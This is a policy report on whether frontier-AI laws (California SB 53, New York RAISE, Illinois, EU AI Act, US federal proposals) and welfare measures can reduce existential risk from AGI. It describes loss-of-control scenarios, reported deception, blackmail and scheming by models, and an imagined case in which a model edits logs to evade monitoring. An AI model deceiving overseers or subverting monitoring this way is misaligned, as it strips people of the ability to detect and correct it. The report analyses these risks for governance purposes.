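# Whether democratic regulation and welfare policy can reduce existential risk from AGI

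## AGI, existential risk and the two kinds of policy in question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Some people who think AGI could lead to catastrophe believe elected governments can reduce the gravest risks to a tolerable level with safety law, income support and public ownership. Others believe that some of the risk comes from the technology itself and would remain however well governments carried out any such policy.

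### Terms, and the state of the technology

Writers define AGI differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI, uses a definition common in expert surveys, systems that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. In *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, Lazar and Pascal (2024) require a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. The definition matters for policy because a machine at the level of the median office worker would be enough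 to raise the questions about wages and welfare, probably well before any machine could upset the military balance between states.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual task. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, requiring a system to be more capable than large organisations of people.

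An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, an early survey of the field, used "existential" for extinction alone and "catastrophic" for harms that kill ten million people or more. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety-engineering method to AI, also counts durable disempowerment and irreversible collapse as existential. If only extinction counts, a dictatorship that lasts forever but leaves everyone alive is not an existential catastrophe, and much of the case for welfare policy no longer concerns existential risk. The wider definition includes harms short of extinction, but only if they can be shown to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires an existential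 argument to explain how humanity's other options become permanently unavailable. Mass unemployment does not qualify without that explanation.

By late 2026 AI systems had done several things that no person had managed, some of which Genewein and colleagues list. AI proved that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can blow up in finite time. It devised faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, an operation AI itself relies on heavily. It also found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let an ordinary user take over a machine, and drafted the patches. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI's abilities across ten cognitive domains as "jagged", strong in mathematics, writing and general knowledge but poor in long-term memory storage and speed. Whether AGI has arrived therefore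 depends partly on the definition. The trend is clearer. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, reports a finding by the evaluation group METR that progress in Anthropic's models has roughly doubled in speed, chiefly because AI now does a larger share of the development.

### Four routes to catastrophe

The International AI Safety Report of 2026, as summarized by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, sorts the dangers of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sorts them into misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing the wrong goals) and systemic risks. For judging policy, it helps to divide them slightly further, by who, if anyone, wants the bad outcome.

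Misuse means someone deliberately uses AI to cause destruction, for example by following its guidance to make a biological weapon. Amodei compares this to terrorists hiring from a country of obedient geniuses. The AI may be working exactly as instructed, so making it more obedient does not reduce this risk and could increase it.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes in ways that people can no longer stop or correct. In the classic argument, which Sotala and Yampolskiy set out, a capable system whose makers got its goal slightly wrong would tend to gather resources and resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with the machine still running. The system would not have to be hostile, since indifference to human survival could be enough to kill everyone. Amodei thinks this argument proves less than its supporters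 suppose, because real models pick up a mix of humanlike motives in training rather than a single goal. But he still takes the risk seriously because researchers have already seen deception, blackmail and scheming in models. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the International AI Safety Report records that some experts call loss of control implausible while others find it likely enough to matter.

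Seizure of power by a few people is also a deliberate use of AI, so it could be classed as misuse. It belongs in a separate category because the culprit may be a government or company that has every legal right to the system and that a law against misuse relies on. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opinions on AI risk, traces the argument in seven speakers. The argument is that powerful AI ends up with a few organisations or states, which use it to watch and subdue everyone else, and that the resulting control may never end. A ruler with enough obedient AI would not need the soldiers and clerks that earlier rulers relied on, who could refuse orders.

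In gradual disempowerment, humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes this happening without any sudden jump in capability, and it can happen without malicious people or disobedient AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes an economic path in which AI becomes good at many tasks, its use spreads, and people lose the jobs that supported them and eventually cannot afford to meet basic needs. Lazar and Pascal sketch a political path in which citizens hand AGI more and more of the work of governing because it does the work better, then let it choose which problems to work on, until little self-government remains. The two paths reinforce each other because economic power brings influence over policy, which brings more economic power.

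Lists of AI dangers often include an intelligence explosion alongside these four. This is rapidly accelerating progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) traces the phrase to the computer scientist I.J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines designing better machines until human intelligence fell far behind. An intelligence explosion would change the speed of everything else, but it would harm nobody by itself, and the world could in principle pass through one and come out well.

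Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips multiply the computing power a dollar buys by about 1.5 each year, investment grows by a factor of about 2.5, and improved algorithms contribute a factor of about 3. The product is roughly 11, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute". This is exponential growth at a steady rate, but the rate would rise if better AI also sped up AI research. Frictions would slow this growth at some point, but nobody knows when. Until then, attackers would get new tools before defenders had prepared for the old ones, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals might hold a decisive lead. Engineers would have less time to notice a fault, and workers and parliaments would have less time to adjust. An intelligence explosion would therefore make the four routes more dangerous, and counting it as a fifth route would count the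 same harm twice.

### Regulation, welfare, and two political traditions

Democratic regulation means binding rules that an elected legislature makes, or authorises an agency to make, and that courts and voters can check. For AI, these rules range from tests for dangerous abilities before a model's release, to licences and liability for damage, to a ban on building certain systems. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs, where a company consults the public on matters the company chooses, from democratic control, where the public sets the agenda and can refuse. By that standard, a company's voluntary safety policy, however good, is not democratic regulation.

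Welfare-oriented policy means measures that protect or share income. Examples are wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay a worker loses on moving to a worse job; a basic income, which goes to everyone without conditions; and a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or pay for services. The link between these measures and human extinction is not obvious, and it runs mainly through gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that this danger is hard to stop at its source, because people want machines that are good at many jobs. Much of the protection therefore has to come later, from how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

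A liberal here means someone who puts individual rights, limited government and open markets first. Such a person could vote for the same AI safety bill as a social democrat, who puts public provision, redistribution and collective control of capital first, but the two would disagree about what to do next.

The liberal starts with preventing harm to others and wants rules that name a danger, rest on evidence, apply to everyone equally and can be challenged in court. Amodei's essay is similar in spirit. He wants government action to be "surgical", as simple as possible and no more burdensome than necessary, and would support much stronger measures only on stronger evidence of concrete danger. To limit concentrated power, the liberal favors competition law, constitutional limits and protection from surveillance. The liberal distrusts state ownership, because a government that owns the best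 AI could seize power itself, but accepts income support, preferably as cash that people can spend as they choose.

For social democrats, the main question is who owns AI. If AI does most of the work, its owners will collect most of the income and before long much of the political influence, and taxing them afterwards means fighting people who are already powerful. On this view, it is better for the public to own part of what produces the income. That suggests public wealth funds, services outside the market, and perhaps a publicly owned AI developer. Lazar and Pascal propose a similar "public option" in AI research, which would work purely in the public interest alongside private companies. They say it would need an order of magnitude more commitment than existing schemes such as the US National AI Research Resource.

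Both programmes have a weakness in addressing existential risk. Waiting for evidence works only if there is time to act on it, and an intelligence explosion might leave none. A government that relies on AI profits for revenue has an incentive to regulate AI safety less strictly.

### What it means to mitigate a risk

To mitigate a risk is to make it smaller. Most of the quarrel is about how much smaller, and which part. Here is an example with purely illustrative numbers, which are not estimates of anything. Suppose that over some period the chance of an existential catastrophe is 4% from misuse, 6% from loss of control and 3% from concentrated power, and that the three are independent. Humanity comes through only by escaping all of them, so the total risk is

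$$1 - (0.96 \times 0.94 \times 0.97) \approx 12.5\%$$

Now a law cuts misuse from 4% to 1%:

$$1 - (0.99 \times 0.94 \times 0.97) \approx 9.7\%$$

The law has removed three quarters of the misuse risk and a little over a fifth of the total. Its sponsor can fairly call it a triumph, but most of the danger remains. Even a law that ended misuse altogether would leave a total risk of 8.8%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the underlying point, without figures, that avoiding existential catastrophe requires avoiding every form of it. Gradual disempowerment would be a fourth factor in the product, though it is awkward to assign even an invented number to something that doesn't happen at a particular moment.

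The example's weakest assumption is that the routes are independent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* notes that misuse can lead to misalignment, when someone corrupts the process that trains a model. Where several routes share a cause, such as a race between companies, one good rule can lower the risk from all of them, and the example understates its benefit. A policy can also lower one risk while raising another. Suppose the law reduces misuse by confining the best models to two or three licensed firms, and that this doubles the risk from concentrated power, from 3% to 6%. The total then returns to 12.5%, which cancels the whole gain. An assessment of any single policy therefore has to cover all the routes, including those the policy was not meant to address.

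### Three answers, and where they come from

The most hopeful answer is that good laws and welfare measures, properly enforced, would be enough to reduce the risk from every route to catastrophe to a level people could reasonably accept, though not necessarily to zero. This is easiest to believe if one thinks the danger comes from people. Eight of the speakers in *Why They Disagree* reason that AI systems are tools with no will of their own, that the harm comes from human decisions, and that civilisational danger therefore begins with human misuse. If they are right, governing what people do with AI would control the danger. Not everyone who is hopeful shares this view of the danger. Kornbluh takes loss of control seriously and calls for democracies to govern faster, which presumes that they can still bring the problem under control. Amodei says the odds are good if people act decisively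 and carefully, but he relies on voluntary steps by companies as well as on law.

A more modest answer is that policy can reduce part of the risk, perhaps a large part, but the rest needs something else, such as a technical way to make AI systems reliably safe. The bleakest answer is that policy cannot reduce the core of the risk because that part is intrinsic, meaning that it remains as long as the technology exists, however well its makers and users are governed. In the example, if 5 of the 6 percentage points for loss of control were intrinsic, no regulation or welfare policy that left AGI in existence could bring the total below 5%.

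Some people reject the premise that AGI poses an existential risk. Grossman (2026) argues in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future* that AI's problems are widespread and multiplying, but that none of them involves a "digital demon" that kills everybody. If so, regulation and welfare policy would have to be justified by their other benefits. In July 2025, Brookings accepted that a superintelligent system could be extremely risky but called the prospect remote because AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research. That reason is now out of date, given METR's finding about the sources of Anthropic's progress.

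Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which began as a 2013 technical report, already contains versions of all three answers. It sorts proposals into action by society, external constraints on AGI (such as confining a system to a closed computer) and internal constraints (designing its goals to be safe). The proposals for society range from doing nothing, to fitting AGI into existing law and markets, to regulating research or giving up the technology.

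The part on fitting AGI into society describes the earlier proposals closest to the liberal and social-democratic programmes. The economist Robin Hanson argued that people should care less about what AGIs want than about whether they obey the law and respect property. He thought humans could then live on their wealth, as pensioners do even though the young could band together and rob them. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected more efficient robots to squeeze humans out of existence unless governments stepped in. He wanted taxes to support the human population and laws requiring every AGI to have safe and subservient programming.

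Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that such arrangements would hold on their own. AGIs might see no reason to keep a bargain with people who had lost nearly all their power. Trade is no protection once the market wage falls below the cost of staying alive, and they cite Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. Clever enough traders could also strip people of their assets without breaking property law. The deepest objection is that humans could not enforce the rules on powerful machines for long, the survey concludes, without the help of AGIs that are themselves trustworthy. A legal and economic settlement would then depend on making AGIs trustworthy, the same technical problem it seemed to offer a way around. It would also need a slow transition, since a small group of AGIs that gained power quickly would leave no time to arrange it.

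Sotala and Yampolskiy were more favorable to regulation. The proposals they reviewed include a US federal board with the power to forbid research that threatens human survival, and a treaty requiring states to regulate or suspend research once experts agreed that there was a reasonable level of concern. John McGinnis wanted governments to fund safe AGI and leave the rest of the field alone. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation in general, because many technologies have come under international rules and an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. But they acknowledged that a single country outside the rules might be enough for disaster, and that no clear line separates AGI from other AI. Writing before any government had tried to regulate AGI, they concluded that regulation could "somewhat reduce" the risk, with research into safe design as the primary solution.

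One of their reasons for caution has since weakened. They thought regulation unlikely in the near future because mainstream academics did not regard AGI as a serious threat, and they reported a suggestion that governments might not act until an "AGI Sputnik", a feat that made the prospect of AGI plain to everyone. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking the council for safeguards. This change in political mood does not answer the argument about enforcement.

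## What laws on the most capable AI models require

Since Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote their survey, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The three American laws mainly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and the stronger American measures are still federal proposals. How much any of these measures could lower the chance of an existential catastrophe depends on the steps by which a legal duty would prevent an accident.

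### Six instruments, from disclosure to liability

Disclosure is the mildest requirement. The company must publish how it looks for dangers and what it found. Someone outside the company then has to read the document, notice a weakness, and have enough leverage to get it fixed in time, which often doesn't happen. The company may not know about the danger, or may describe its methods too vaguely for anyone to criticize. A more dependable effect of disclosure is that prosecutors can enforce the company's written promises.

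Incident reporting is meant to keep a fault that has already occurred from leading to a larger accident. The company that notices the fault tells an agency, which warns other companies or changes a rule. The agency needs staff who understand the report and the legal power to act on it. Reporting also depends on small accidents coming before big ones, since nobody could learn from one that killed everyone. If a model conceals its misbehavior, the company cannot report it.

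An outside auditor can see a company's unpublished records and check whether staff ran the tests they described. This makes an audit a good defense against a company that cuts corners, but a poor one against a danger for which nobody has invented a test. The company also usually picks and pays the auditor.

In pre-release testing, examiners look for dangerous abilities in a model, and a law can let an agency block the release if they find any. This can prevent a catastrophe only if the tests detect the danger, officials are willing to hold back a very profitable product, and the courts support them. Even if the release is blocked, a model can do harm while it is still inside the company, by escaping its operators' control or by doing the research that produces a more dangerous successor.

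Licensing applies earlier, requiring a company to show that it is fit to train a frontier model before it gets permission to do so. This power lets a regulator oversee what happens inside the company, but the regulator has to judge a model that nobody has built yet. If few firms can get a license, few firms will control the technology. As in the earlier numerical example, that concentration could cancel the gain from reduced misuse.

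Liability works through money. A company that expects to pay for the damage it causes should spend on preventing it, and it can use knowledge that no regulator has. The trouble is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected saving to society is

$$0.001 \times \$10\ \text{trillion} = \$10\ \text{billion}$$

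so the safeguard is well worth buying. If the company is worth $200 billion, however, its own expected saving is only

$$0.001 \times \$200\ \text{billion} = \$200\ \text{million}$$

and it has no financial reason to spend $3 billion. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. It gets worse as the disaster gets bigger, and after human extinction there would be no plaintiffs. Liability is therefore a strong instrument against accidents that a company could survive and pay for, and a weak one against the catastrophes at issue here.

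### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and most of its provisions took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes it as a pared-back successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024 amid industry opposition.

The statute, reproduced in the document archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. "Large" developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties.

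SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting with no meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

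The threshold of fifty casualties is far below extinction, which is sensible because a law that applied only to extinction would never produce any evidence. The requirement of a single incident is more limiting, because it entirely excludes gradual disempowerment, which has no such incident. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", which leaves out much of the danger that a government might use AI to entrench itself.

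A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it defines dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it secures its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it uses outside assessors. It must then comply with this framework, so California enforces a standard that each company writes for itself. The company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. About every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, including use before release.

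Developers below the revenue threshold must still report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines covers only large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no revenue could therefore train the most capable model in the world and face no fine under that section. The compute threshold could also miss capable models as algorithms improve. If they keep improving at the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, about threefold a year, a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation model two years later with about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, well below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

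New York's law uses almost the same definitions as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the final one on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is stricter than California's law in several ways. A company must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. It must also describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules without new legislation, and the companies pay its costs.

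The New York law also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to registration than to licensing, because the statement mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the section does not require the office to judge whether a model is safe.

Illinois added an audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the law the first in the country to require independent audits of frontier developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports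 on whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The auditor therefore assesses whether the company followed its own framework, but the Act does not require an opinion on whether the framework is any good.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers far more than frontier models, but one chapter deals with general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its definition of systemic risk is much broader than California's. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, and it doesn't require a minimum number of deaths or that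 the harm come from a single incident.

A company with such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

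The Act also has stronger enforcement. The Commission can examine a model itself and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission uses this power to block a model after it has reached the market, and no official has to approve its release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point, which weakens its control over models that a company does not release.

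| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Act | EU AI Act (systemic risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>25</sup>, as a presumption |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | Without undue delay |
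| Outside check | Company describes its use of third parties | Same as California | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | Commission can evaluate the model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

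The maximum fines differ by orders of magnitude. For a company with €50 billion in yearly turnover, the European maximum is €1.5 billion, or 3% of turnover. California's maximum is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue, even for the smallest company it applies to.

There is little enforcement to judge these laws by. In December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and the Commission had been able to impose fines for four months. In California, only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, and companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services begins publishing anonymized summaries in January 2027, so outsiders had no official count of incidents during the law's first year.

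### An imagined model under SB 53

Suppose that Tamarack, an invented Californian company with $2 billion in revenue last year, begins training a model in March. The model has 600 billion parameters and will read 25 trillion tokens (word fragments). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, which gives

$$6 \times (6 \times 10^{11}) \times (2.5 \times 10^{13}) = 9 \times 10^{25}$$

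That is just under the threshold. But Tamarack also plans reinforcement learning that will take another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The statute covers anyone who has started training and *intends* to use that much, so Tamarack is a large frontier developer from the first day, though it doesn't need anyone's permission to continue.

Tamarack's framework is already on its website. In it, the company promises to add filters before releasing a model that can give expert-level help with a biological weapon. Tamarack chose that threshold and the test for it.

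By June the model is writing much of the company's code. Tamarack assesses the risk from this internal use and sends the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary. In August its testers find that the model falls slightly short of the biological threshold. Tamarack releases the model in September and publishes a transparency report the same day. The report summarizes the tests and their results and says how far outsiders took part, which may be not at all. No official has to see the report before the public does. If the model had crossed the threshold and Tamarack had released it without the filters, the company would have broken its own framework, and the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $1 million.

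On October 3, engineers discover that a copy of the model running on the company's servers has been editing logs so that the monitoring system misses some of its actions. Nobody has been hurt. Whether Tamarack must report this depends on the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches. Three cover only harm that has already happened, which can be death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Editing the logs was clearly deception of this kind, but Tamarack's own staff and lawyers make the first judgment on whether it demonstrates the increased risk.

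If they decide that it qualifies, the report is due by October 18. Under New York's law, once it takes effect, a report on the same discovery would be due by October 6 if the engineers understood immediately what they had found. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may send it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 does not let the office order the model shut down, and Tamarack can keep selling it.

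If Tamarack doesn't report the problem, an employee responsible for assessing such risks can go to the attorney general, and the law forbids retaliation. The fine for failing to report is again at most $1 million, which is less than five hours of Tamarack's revenue at about $5.5 million a day. The law brings the problem to the government's attention if Tamarack is honest or the employee is brave enough to report it, but it leaves Tamarack to decide whether to fix it.

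### The federal proposals of 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why his company, Anthropic, supported laws like this and why he now thinks them inadequate. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, people could see that AI might become dangerous but not how, so a detailed law would probably have aimed at the wrong things. He had seen the same fault in Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where a fixed list of requirements could direct 95% of the compliance effort to minor matters and omit some of the biggest risks. Transparency laws were a way to gather evidence first. He thinks the evidence is sufficient now that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, has shown how much damage a frontier model could do to computer security.

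His proposal is modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those dangers. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with safeguards against political favoritism. The testers could be a government agency or private firms that the government authorizes and inspects. Companies would also have to meet security standards for their model weights and report incidents promptly.

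This would fix the main weakness in the Tamarack example, since people outside the company would run the tests and the government could block deployment. Including automated research also matters, because a test for weapons would miss a model's contribution to an intelligence explosion. But the company could still use a blocked model internally, where automated research takes place. Also, aircraft inspectors know what makes aircraft crash, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a very capable model will stay under control. Amodei himself expects that AI may come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than an airplane, perhaps relatively soon, and that stricter measures may then be necessary.

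On June 4, 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

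On July 23 Obernolte introduced part of the draft separately as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes a bill that scales its duties to the developer's size and includes risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois already has roughly the same measures, which the bill would apply nationally.

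The Senate talks went further. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported in September that negotiators were debating a duty to design AI products safely. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays the terms described by Rozen's sources. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might gain the power to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

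A duty of this kind, known in law as a duty of care, would fix one weakness of SB 53. A company could no longer satisfy the law by following its own lax framework, because a court could decide whether the company had taken reasonable care. But it is harder to say what care is reasonable when nobody knows how to guarantee control of a very capable model. If a court compared each company with the rest of the industry, it might excuse all of them.

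The senators in the talks were John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had published no text by mid-September, and according to Stan, they disagreed mainly about who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, thought the bill was the most likely route to action in 2026 but expected it to face difficulties. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that President Trump remained opposed to regulation.

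Other Democrats focused on liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go further than all of these and belongs with the proposals for bans.

Congress had enacted none of these by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the differing state laws to remain after the November midterm elections but thinks the results could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

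### Whether federal law should override the states

Most of the federal proposals would create a national standard in return for limiting the states' power to set their own, which lawyers call preemption. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) gives the sponsors' case for a single clear framework that protects Americans from new risks and keeps the United States ahead in AI. Their case has some merit, because a model released in one state is available in all of them, and the federal government has intelligence agencies and weapons scientists that no state can match.

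Trump has tried to get the same result without a statute. In December 2025 he signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband money, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. New York enacted its AI safety bill a week later anyway. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) observed that New York and California were setting de facto national rules while Congress struggled to agree. Lawmakers estimate that those two states and Illinois together make up roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

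The complaint that state laws form a patchwork seems overstated for laws on catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophe, and differ mainly on deadlines and audits. A company could meet the strictest version everywhere without great trouble. All three states also let a company comply by meeting an equivalent federal standard. California and New York allow this for incident reports, and Illinois allows it more broadly if the federal standard includes comparable independent audits.

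The effect on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress gave a federal agency the power to block dangerous models, losing SB 53's transparency reports would matter little by comparison. If it instead froze state laws for three years and imposed weaker duties, the country would have less protection than before, and no state could respond to a new danger in AI development during that time. Opponents fear the second outcome, with some reason given the history of the state laws.

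### Whether governments would use these powers well

Economists of the "public choice" school, who study politicians and officials as people with interests of their own, would question this report's assumption that lawmakers want to reduce the risk. Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize better than large groups whose members each have little at stake. George Stigler went further in 1971, arguing that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A few AI companies have billions of dollars at stake in each rule. A catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth and prevent later generations from being born, but most of those people can't vote for California's lawmakers.

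Some state AI laws are weaker than the bills first proposed. California's SB 1047 failed, and a milder law took its place. New York's original bill allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as IAPP reports, but the final law cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill from February 2026, would have shielded developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker blamed Washington's inaction on politicians who are "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reports. Proposals for stricter rules also have company money behind them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company intends to give its legislative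 proposals substantial financial backing. He may well be right about the danger, but a company that helps write the rules is also likely to find them easy to meet.

The other half of the objection is about time. Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster, because voters don't see the disaster that was avoided. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, though they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

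Bad regulation could be more dangerous than no regulation. A certificate from an agency captured by industry may persuade customers and governments to trust a model that they would otherwise have handled carefully. The Illinois liability bill would have removed a reason for caution and required only paperwork in return. Rules that only giant firms can afford to follow would concentrate power. Useless requirements would also take up time that safety staff need for useful ones.

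The public can organize to counter the industry's influence. Three states passed their laws while the industry was rich and well connected, and two of them did so after the president had ordered his administration to fight such laws. Amodei describes public worry about AI as democratic accountability working as it should, and thinks it has made policymakers unusually willing to act. But elections work best on harms that voters have already felt, such as lost jobs or rising electricity bills, so they are less suited to dealing with existential risks.

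Citizens' assemblies could help with the time problem. Organizers choose ordinary people by lot to hear from experts and make recommendations. Members don't have to raise campaign money or seek reelection. In 2017, Ireland's assembly recommended legalizing abortion, which politicians had avoided for decades, and two thirds of voters agreed in a referendum the next year. France's climate convention of 150 citizens was less successful, and the government and parliament dropped or weakened many of its 149 proposals. Under Lazar and Pascal's distinction, an assembly that only advises is a democratic input, and control stays with the people who receive the advice.

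Other dangerous industries offer better evidence that regulators can do their job under pressure. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept refusing to approve it without more data, despite repeated complaints from the company. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere, but in few in the United States. Kelsey could refuse because the law let her block a drug before it was sold, and no official in California has a comparable power over an AI model.

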